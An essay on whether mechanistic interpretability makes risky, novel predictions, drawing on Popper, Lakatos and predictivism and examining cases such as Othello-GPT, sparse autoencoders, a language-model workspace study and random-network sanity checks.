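# Novel Predictions and Practical Payoffs as Tests of Mechanistic Interpretability

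## What counts as a novel prediction or a practical payoff

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and computations that cause it. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, the weights, come from an automated training process. Its developers choose how it learns, but they do not specify how it should solve any task, and usually they do not know how it does. Researchers can inspect everything in the network and still not understand it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares their position to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

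Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability has become a mature science. "Mature" here means roughly that the field is in what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, a period in which a shared "paradigm" supplies the puzzles that scientists solve (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thomas Kuhn*). In a less settled field, researchers still argue about what a solution would look like. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with it. Prediction and practical payoff are separate tests under this definition, so a result can pass one and fail the other.

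### The basic tools, in one example

CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, learned to predict which text appeared with which picture on the internet. If an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classifies the photograph as a phone. Kästner and Crook recount in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain.

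As CLIP processes the photograph, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A neuron is a single unit that outputs one of them. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues note, so instead of interpreting neurons one by one, researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's computation that the activations represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers can't see directly but posit to explain what they do see. A common working assumption is that each feature has a direction, a vector v in the space of activations, and that the activations lie further along v the more strongly the feature is present.

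The researcher could look for a "phone" direction by training a probe, a small classifier that takes in the activations and returns the probability that the picture contains a phone. If a probe trained only on photographs of phones also gives a high probability for the written word, the two probably share a feature. This is weak evidence about causes, because a probe picks up correlations and CLIP may not use the information the probe reads.

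Steering tests whether a direction v causally affects CLIP's answer. The researcher replaces the activations h for a bare apple with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. If CLIP now answers "phone", the direction has some influence on the answer. In activation patching, which is more targeted, the researcher runs CLIP on both the labelled apple and the bare apple, then copies chosen activations from the bare-apple run into the labelled-apple run. If the answer changes back to "apple", those activations probably carried the label's effect.

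All of this requires a guess about which feature to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the f's are zero for any given input. The researcher looks at which pictures make a particular f large and gives it a name, such as "phone, seen or written". The name is a hypothesis about what that f represents. A circuit is a larger hypothesis that a set of connected parts carries out one computation. Here the circuit might run from parts that recognise letters, through the phone feature, to the final answer.

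Sharkey and colleagues divide mechanistic interpretability work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description. Most disputes start at the checking step, because different explanations can fit the same observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Suppose one researcher thinks CLIP responds to the text on a label, and another thinks it treats any white rectangle on a piece of fruit as a screen. Both explanations fit every labelled apple so far, but they predict different results for an apple with a blank label.

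### Risky predictions

The classic argument for testing theories by risky predictions comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled describing a child patient to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler could have explained any case this way. Inferiority feelings could explain both why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and why another dies trying to save the child. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly shifted away from it, which astronomers could photograph only during an eclipse. Eddington's 1919 expedition found the shift, and its definite absence would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from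 a risky prediction, one where anyone without the theory would have expected a different result.

Researchers can easily fall into Adler's habit when naming features. If the "phone" feature also responds to a remote control, they can rename it "handheld device". If it then responds to a photograph of a keyboard, they can rename it "electronics". Each new name fits every observation so far but rules out slightly fewer possible results.

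Applied strictly, Popper's standard would rule out a lot of good science. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, pointed out that Newton's theory could not properly explain the moon's motion when he published it, and physicists kept it anyway. Lakatos thought we should judge whole research programmes. Each has a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists blame when a prediction fails. A progressive programme leads to the discovery of new facts. For example, Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet last seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did. In a degenerating programme, people build theories only to accommodate facts they already know.

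In interpretability, the hard core might be the idea that networks compute with features that lie along directions. When steering along one direction has no effect, researchers blame the dictionary or the choice of layer and keep the idea. Lakatos would not object, as long as the repairs keep leading to new findings. He also asked for leniency towards young programmes, which "may take decades before they get off the ground".

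The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected to this leniency, arguing that a standard under which no one ever has to give up is hard to tell apart from "anything goes". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos's letters contain no developed answer. The entry also recounts an embarrassing case from 1974, when Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large IQ differences between generations that heredity could not explain. The case is a reason to be cautious about harsh verdicts on a field as young as interpretability.

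### New in time and new in use

Popper and the early Lakatos wanted the predicted fact to be unknown when the theory appeared. Mercury's orbit is a problem for that rule. It slowly rotates in a way that Newton's theory could not fully explain. Astronomers had known this for more than fifty years before Einstein's general relativity accounted for it, and most thought it counted in Einstein's favour. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, therefore proposed that a known fact can still be novel if the theorist did not devise the theory to explain it. Eric Barnes's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this use-novelty, as opposed to novelty in time.

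John Worrall took the idea further by asking whether the theorist *needed* the fact to arrive at the theory. The wave theory of light does not by itself give the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits, but those fringes then support the theory with that wavelength filled in only if there is independent reason to think that light is a wave. If the physicist then uses the same wavelength to correctly predict the result of a one-slit experiment, that result supports the theory unconditionally.

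Steering has the same structure. The claim "CLIP has a phone direction" doesn't specify the layer, the vector v, or the strength α. A researcher who adjusts all three until the apple turns into a phone has measured the claim's free parameters. If the same settings also turn a banana and a hammer into phones, that result is the equivalent of the one-slit experiment.

Use-novelty is probably the better standard for interpretability, since people often know what a model does long before anyone explains it. But it depends on what the researcher was thinking. Researchers who already knew a result may have shaped the hypothesis around it without noticing, which is a good reason to write predictions down beforehand.

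### Does prediction count for more than accommodation?

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting a result supports a theory more than explaining a known one. William Whewell held that a theory could not predict surprising facts by luck, and John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Barnes defines strong predictivism as the view that a prediction is intrinsically better evidence than an accommodation, which is an explanation fitted to results already in hand. Weak predictivism is the view that a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit in the theory.

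Few people defend the strong view. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and that those grounds support the hypothesis while the timing adds nothing. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that it would be mysterious if the support for a hypothesis depended on how someone came up with it.

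Patrick Maher's coin-tossing example shows the appeal of the weak view. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the next. Another writes down all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. The second person's forecast for toss 100 deserves far more trust, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹ and a reliable method is a more likely explanation. But Marc Lange pointed out that the difference nearly disappears if the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, since anyone can then see the pattern. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), denies that the order of theory and evidence matters even in Maher's own account.

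The most useful account here is *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004), which ties the value of prediction to overfitting, or matching the noise in a set of data along with the pattern. In its example, a scientist named Penny builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while another, Annie, builds hers after seeing all of it. Their theories can be compared by the Akaike score, log P(data | best-fitting version) − k, which rewards fit and subtracts a penalty for k, the number of adjustable parameters. If both scores are available, it no longer matters who predicted what. But if nobody can see the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's successful predictions are evidence that she did not overfit.

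Interpretability is usually closer to the second situation. A paper reports one layer, one set of prompts and one feature out of thousands, and readers cannot tell how many alternatives the researchers tried and dropped, so k is unknown. A prediction fixed in advance partly makes up for not knowing k.

Dellsén argues on the other side that accommodated data are less open to suspicion of fraud, because a scientist cannot have doctored data to suit a hypothesis that did not exist yet. The point is sound but matters less for models with public weights, because anyone can rerun the experiment.

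### How much one result is worth

Much of this dispute depends on the likelihood ratio, P(E|H)/P(E|not-H), which measures how strongly a result E supports a hypothesis H. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The odds on H after the experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a sceptic is 20% confident that a particular circuit carries the label's effect in CLIP, and that if it does, patching the circuit has a 90% chance of turning "phone" back into "apple". If the patch has only a 5% chance of working under the rival hypotheses, then seeing it work multiplies the sceptic's odds by 18, from 1:4 to 4.5:1, which is about 82% confidence. If it has an 80% chance under the rivals, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and raises the sceptic's confidence to about 22%, even though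 the experiment and its published graph could look identical in both cases.

The rivals' figure can reach 80% in ordinary ways. The patch may overwrite so much of the network's activity that the label's influence would vanish whatever route it took. The researcher may also have searched many sites for one that flips the answer. If patching an irrelevant site has a 5% chance of flipping the answer by luck, someone who tries 31 such sites, each independent of the others, has a chance of 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80%, of finding at least one that does. The ratio then cannot exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25. Testing that site again on new photographs brings the rivals' figure back to 5%.

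The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe when a hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it if false. One of her examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found strong correlations, but with so many pairs, chance alone would probably have produced some. Searching through an SAE's thousands of features for correlations carries the same risk. Mayo also shows that accommodation can be safe. A hypothesis about a class's average exam score, calculated from the list of scores, comes straight from the data, yet it could hardly fit them if it were false. So the timing of a prediction and its riskiness need separate checks.

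Nobody knows exactly how likely a predicted result would be if a rival explanation were true, but researchers can estimate it by patching random sites or steering along random directions and counting how often the model's answer changes. Formal tests of circuit claims are meant to make this kind of comparison systematic. The probability can be high, since some interpretability methods return convincing features even from networks with random weights.

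### Practical payoff

A practical payoff is a result that someone outside the study used to decide, build or repair something. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport weapons scanner that, like CLIP, can misidentify an object when a written label is attached to it. If the operator read about the text-sensitive neurons and changed the scanner, that would be a payoff. It would be stronger evidence for interpretability if no simpler method, or baseline, would have led to the same repair. Kästner and Crook hold that ordinary reliability testing could not have foreseen the problem. That seems right for tests on a standard set of photographs, but a tester who stuck handwritten labels on objects might have found it in an afternoon. Knowledge of the neurons would beat that baseline only if it yielded something more, such as a list of the other signs that will fool the scanner.

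A payoff can come without understanding. LIME, an older method, fits a simple linear model around a single decision to show which parts of the input mattered. It has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, as Kästner and Crook acknowledge, but it doesn't show how either one works inside. Engineers could likewise steer a model successfully along a direction they have mislabeled, because the effect doesn't depend on the label.

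Understanding can also come without a practical payoff. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. People might do this with simple carrying, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. It is a real discovery about how a network computes, but it has little practical use because hardly anyone needs a neural network for modular addition.

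These distinctions leave four questions to ask of any claimed success:

1. Did the researchers state the prediction before they had the result? A dated public record is best. Failing that, they should at least not have used the result in building the explanation.
2. Was the result unlikely unless the explanation was true? This is the likelihood ratio again, and it depends on the rival explanations and on how many things the researchers tried.
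3. Did the method beat a baseline? The comparison should be with the best simple alternative, such as prompting the model or reading its outputs, given similar effort.
4. Did anyone outside the study act on it? A demonstration that somebody could does not count.

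## The case that interpretability has made risky predictions that came true

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed studying neural networks the way biologists study cells, by looking closely at small parts and testing what each one does. They agreed that the field had no paradigm yet in Kuhn's sense, but they thought its claims were falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how editing its weights will change the network's behaviour. People who hold this view think several predictions of this general kind have since come true, including one that a well-informed colleague expected to fail.

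### The board inside an Othello-playing network

That prediction was about Othello, a board game in which black and white take turns placing pieces. A new piece flips any line of enemy pieces that it traps, so one move can change squares far away. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) only to predict the next move in random legal games. They gave it each game as a list of moves, without the board. They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations.

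*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Neel Nanda, 2023) recounts how Li and colleagues probed the network's activations for the state of the board. Linear probes, which look for one direction each for "black", "white" and "empty", had an error rate of 20.4%. Probes with one extra nonlinear layer had an error rate of 1.7%. These probes failed on a network with random weights, so they were detecting something the trained network had learned. When Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probes' output matched a different board, the network played moves that were legal on the new board, even if no real game could have reached it.

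This seemed to conflict with the linear-representation hypothesis, the working assumption that each feature has a direction. The network clearly used the board, but apparently didn't store it as directions. Nanda thought the network might use a nonlinear code, or might store some simpler features linearly, from which the probe computed the board. He leaned towards the second explanation, but thought Li's interventions were moderate evidence for the first, which would "break a lot of my beliefs".

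Nanda found the simpler features after noticing neurons that fired on every other move. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 responded on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. In both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move, so the neuron responded to whose pieces they were.

A little algebra shows why linear probes had missed this. For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the piece is black and −1 if it is white, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then m = sp is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the network stores m, a probe for colour has to recover s = mp. A linear probe can add m and p but can't multiply them. Since p is positive about half the time and negative the other half, the "mine" direction means black on one move and white on the next, and a probe trained on all moves learns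 almost nothing from it. One nonlinear layer is enough to do the multiplication. (The linear probes presumably got most squares right anyway because "empty" means the same thing on every move.)

Nanda's linear probe, trained on only one player's moves, was nearly perfect on those moves. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's moves once he flipped its output. He then reversed the activations' coordinate along the "mine/yours" direction for a single square, and the network played legally on the changed board. Later attempts needed some tuning, and he looked only at case studies. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also controlled the network with simple vector arithmetic in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) used a different intervention to show that the linear board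 representation affects the next move from about halfway through the network.

According to Nanda, Olah "pre-registered" the view that the probe was computing on top of a linear code, in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, who thought the code was truly nonlinear. Nanda learned of the discussion only afterwards and doesn't quote it, so it is much weaker evidence of a prediction than a dated public record. But the result was in doubt, since someone who knew the network well expected the opposite. Nanda's test also has a good control, because the same kind of probe on the same network had failed for black and white.

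However, the hypothesis may be more flexible than this suggests. A nonlinear probe takes linear readings of the activations and then combines them, so once Li's probes worked, there had to be *some* set of linear readings from which one could calculate the board. The risky prediction was that these readings would be simple, with one distinction per square that a person could name and use to steer the network. Nobody seems to have said beforehand how complicated the features could get before the hypothesis counted as wrong. If each square had needed forty strange features, a defender could still have called the code linear. The readings turned out to be about as simple as they could have been, which is why this is probably the field's best example. But this is one small network playing a game with a known right answer, and Nanda calls extending the lesson to language models speculative.

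### Pictures designed to fool a vision model

In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Shan Carter, Olah and colleagues mapped an image classifier's activations by generating a picture of what each region of activation space responds to. One picture linked to "great white shark" looked like a baseball, perhaps because red stitching on white resembles an open mouth. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They could also make the network classify a frying pan as a wok by adding noodles.

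The noodles are less impressive, since anyone who had looked through photographs of woks might have guessed that they would work. Someone who hadn't looked inside the network would probably not have thought of the baseball. But the guess and the test appeared in the same article, so readers can't tell how many other objects the researchers pasted in without success. Pasting any large object onto a whale could also change the classification, so the natural control is to try a tennis ball, a clock and a few dozen other objects, and count how often the network classifies the image as "great white shark".

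### Frequency detectors in networks and mice

Olah and colleagues also suggested that different networks learn similar features, much as different animals have similar cells. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives an example. It describes fifteen neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond where fine detail meets a smoother or blurrier area, such as a microphone's mesh against an out-of-focus background. The researchers had not expected to find such neurons. They traced how the network builds them from general detectors of fine and coarse texture, and how later neurons use them to detect the edges of objects. They also found similar neurons in three other networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

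Mice have a similar kind of cell, but neuroscientists didn't discover it by reading this, predicting that mice would have one, and looking for it, which would have been an excellent test. For *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at 5,100 natural images. They trained a neural network to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to generate twenty images per neuron that should all excite the neuron strongly while looking as different from each other as possible. For many neurons, the images combined a fine texture that could shift around with a coarser pattern that had to stay put. The boundary between the two tended to line up with the edges of objects.

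Ding and colleagues designed their approach, which they call data-driven, to avoid assuming what the neurons respond to most strongly. The 2021 article ends with only a guess that frequency detection "might well be commonplace in both natural and artificial vision systems". It doesn't mention mice or give a result that would count against the idea. So two searches arrived at similar results, which is some evidence that vision systems converge. But with so many kinds of neuron on both sides, a few resemblances were likely anyway. Researchers already knew, for example, that animals also have curve detectors.

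The mouse study does contain a risky prediction of another kind. The researchers generated the images overnight and showed them to the same neurons the next day. The network predicted that each image would produce at least 85% of the neuron's response to its most exciting image, and the average in living mice was 75%. Only 0.17% of 41 million crops of natural images passed even 64%, so an arbitrary picture would almost certainly have failed. Generating an image that excites a chosen unit is a standard interpretability technique, and here it made correct predictions about real brain cells.

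### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions overlapping. This would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, there should be a dictionary with more directions than neurons, in which each direction has a single meaning. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea in small artificial networks and proposed looking for such dictionaries in real ones.

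A year later, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model. They split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text, and found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The expectation had been published before the result.

It is less clear how surprising the result was. Researchers had already used sparse dictionaries to separate the senses of a word in older language systems. SAE training also favors using few features at a time, which may produce readable features whether or not the network uses them. Readable features are therefore only modest evidence for superposition, and the disappointing results SAEs later had on practical tasks are another reason for caution.

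### The workspace in Claude

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic announced, in *A global workspace in language models*, that it had found something like a workspace inside its Claude models. Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later developed it. The theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the functions of such a workspace in Claude and took no position on whether it has experiences.

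Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to say. For layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activations at that layer and h_final is the activations at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. They average over a thousand prompts so that the result reflects what the activations generally dispose the model to say. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output step gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The "J-space" consists of activations that are a sum of a few such directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

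The researchers partly predicted this result and partly discovered it. They searched only for directions tied to words the model could output, then found, "rather surprisingly", that the same directions had the other properties of a workspace. Because they defined the directions by their effect on output, it is not very surprising that changing them changes the model's reports.

Other experiments tested a consequence of the existing theory. If Claude has a workspace, flexible reasoning should depend on it and routine processing should not. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French when asked, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The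 pattern held across eight passages. In a broader test, removing the strongest J-space directions brought accuracy on two-step reasoning close to zero at the heaviest setting, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgments.

The word "routine" weakens this prediction. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could *define* automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space, but then the prediction could never fail. They also acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space. So the selectivity results count as tests of a risky prediction only where it was obvious beforehand which task was routine, as it was for naming a language versus continuing to write in it.

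Outsiders supplied some of the better predictions. Anthropic showed a draft to Dehaene and Naccache, whose response appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They objected that the draft had not shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. They asked for a test with input at the threshold, where the theory predicts that ignition will either happen fully or not at all.

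Anthropic's version used sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", filling the gap with a blend (1 − α)e_B + αe_A, where e_A and e_B are the model's input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activations moved smoothly from one country to the other as α increased. From about 38% of the way through the model, where the J-space starts to carry meaningful content, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured it without the Jacobian lens. Janiak and colleagues had already found sharp boundaries of this kind in middle layers, which makes the result less surprising. The theory still gets some extra support from the fact that the sharp switching starts where the workspace begins.

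The other tests that Dehaene and Naccache proposed had mixed results. One tested whether the J-space helps Claude avoid naming something. Removing a concept's direction in the early workspace layers made Claude fail to avoid naming it about five times as often, but barely affected its ability to name it. Preliminary results also suggest that the J-space matters for linking two words across a gap, as the theory predicts. But doing arithmetic while holding another concept in mind hurt performance only moderately, and the J-space seemed to hold around 25 concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Further analysis suggested that many of the 25 were facets of the same idea, with only one or two coherent ideas per layer. This explanation may well be right, but it was offered after the mismatch was found. Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test with patterned sequences,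 but give no result for it.

Gurnee and colleagues also predicted from their account that training Claude on what it would say if interrupted would change how it thinks when uninterrupted. They trained a smaller Claude model to reflect on ethical principles when asked, then tested it without asking. Its average dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when they removed the related J-space directions. Nanda, who also contributed to the external commentary, liked the technique but thought that other theories could have motivated it. If so, the likelihood ratio is modest regardless of the size of the effect.

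### The missing hit rate

One objection to this case is that people remember the predictions that worked and nobody keeps a list of the ones that failed, so nobody knows what fraction succeeded. The field as a whole has the same problem as a researcher who tries many patching sites and reports only the one that works.

This objection matters less for very unlikely results. If a result has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening by luck, it would take about 690 independent attempts to have even odds of seeing it at least once. Luck is not a serious explanation for a nearly perfect readout of the Othello board that also lets researchers control the network's moves, however many other projects failed that year. But the objection seriously weakens the broader claim that the linear-representation hypothesis is a reliable guide to networks nobody has studied yet, because judging that claim requires knowing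 about the failures as well.

Nanda's commentary reports both successful and failed replications. With two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated many of the workspace experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. The tests on multilingual text and typos replicated, and swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so those results did not show that the model was reasoning through the step. Nanda suspects that the poetry and arithmetic tests failed because of experimenter error or a weaker model, and that the factual questions were too easy. He may be right, though Lakatos said scientists blame auxiliary assumptions like these when a prediction fails. Because the list of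 experiments came from someone else's paper, readers can at least count the failures. Doing the same for a few dozen published claims, on models chosen in advance, would give a first estimate of how often the field's predictions succeed.

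## The case that most findings are stories told afterwards

Sceptics say nobody knows the field's hit rate because most researchers never make a prediction. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that people mainly use interpretability to analyse behaviour they have already seen, and that interpretability has shown little ability to predict anything. In a typical project, a researcher might pick one feature in a language model, read the twenty passages that activate it most strongly, and name it "legal disputes". The researcher then writes some prompts about lawsuits, turns the feature up, and finds that the model talks more about courts. The resulting paper presents the passages, the name and the steering result.

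Each step involves choices that readers can't see. The twenty passages are a tiny share of those that activate the feature at all, and the label "arguments" or "formal English" might have fitted them equally well. The effect is likely to look clearest on prompts about lawsuits. The researcher may also have tried three layers, five steering strengths, four sets of prompts and two ways of measuring the effect, which makes 120 combinations. A few will probably look like successes by luck, and one is enough for a paper. This can happen without anyone cheating, because most people would see trying these combinations as part of getting the experiment to work.

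### Explanations that fell apart

Reading only the strongest examples led to a well-known mistake with BERT, a language model from Google. As Hendrycks and Hiscott recount in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked in 2021 for the sentences that most activated a single neuron and found a convincing pattern. On a different dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. It could happen if, for example, a neuron responds to any mention of a year, because its top examples in a collection of football reports might all be about cup finals.

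Many researchers concluded that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. Sparse autoencoders became a popular way to separate a neuron's several meanings, but Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that the autoencoders need the same resource-intensive causal checks as the older methods.

Even the standard example of a neuron with several meanings is now in dispute. This neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually explained it by superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features into the same ones. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, the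 neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Among the critics quoted in the report, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

This is awkward for the field whichever explanation is right, because both came after people had seen the cats and the cars, and at least one is wrong. Cammarata reports that changing the architecture, while keeping the model size and training data the same, made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where almost none had been. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, those changes shouldn't have helped so much. But the figure depends on what counts as easy to interpret, and Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. One simple test of the V-shape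 explanation would be to show the neuron a V that is neither a cat nor a car, such as a flock of geese.

Interventions can produce illusions too, even though they are supposed to protect against mistakes like these. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching along a direction can switch on a pathway the network wasn't using. For example, suppose a network's activations have a coordinate u that tracks whether a sentence is about Paris or Rome but doesn't affect the answer, and a coordinate w that would affect the answer but is always zero on such sentences. A Paris sentence then has (u, w) = (1, 0) and a Rome sentence has (−1, 0).

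A researcher searches for the direction that best switches the answer and finds the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. Copying the Paris sentence's coordinate along this diagonal into the Rome sentence adds (1, 1) to its activations, which become (0, 1). The answer changes because w has gone from 0 to 1. This is misleading evidence that the network stores the city along the diagonal, because u has no effect on the answer and w does not normally carry information about the city. A researcher who also patches along u alone and w alone can detect the illusion, since neither patch changes the answer.

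### Convincing features in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so a few matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability research produces similar false positives. Using probes, SAEs, circuit searches and other methods, researchers have found plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

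The objection is older than the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how researchers noticed, around 2018, that probes often seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In computer vision, others doubted saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly affect a classifier's output. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a finding that the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, but the same problem has come back.

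*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a separate language model read examples of what activated the feature and wrote a description. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that had activated the feature. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores.

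As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model a fresh random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent meaning. Those features scored close to chance. So the test can tell structure from noise, but a random network has structure as well, and it probably comes from the text. Suppose the vector for a word is x = Dz, where z lists the features present and D holds one direction for each feature. A random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, which gives

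Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an SAE can still find features that respond to particular words. Real layers are not purely linear, but in toy experiments random networks seemed to preserve this structure and possibly even strengthen it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In random networks, features mostly activated on one word or a few. In trained networks, features became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect if the network builds up more abstract features. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also wider for small models. That fits Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which found a clear difference between a trained one-layer model and a random one in 2023. Heap and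 colleagues say that SAEs may well capture something real in trained models, but they object to using the average score as proof.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common features, which is worrying for safety work because a feature for something like deception might be rare.

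On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions, or patterns of when features activate, they had fixed at or near random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on readability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on tests of whether single features match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. However, each restricted SAE could still learn its other parts. In the mildest version, the directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starting points, which left up to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of each direction's squared length free to adapt. The result therefore shows that the standard scores are a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features, but it doesn't show that training an SAE achieves nothing.

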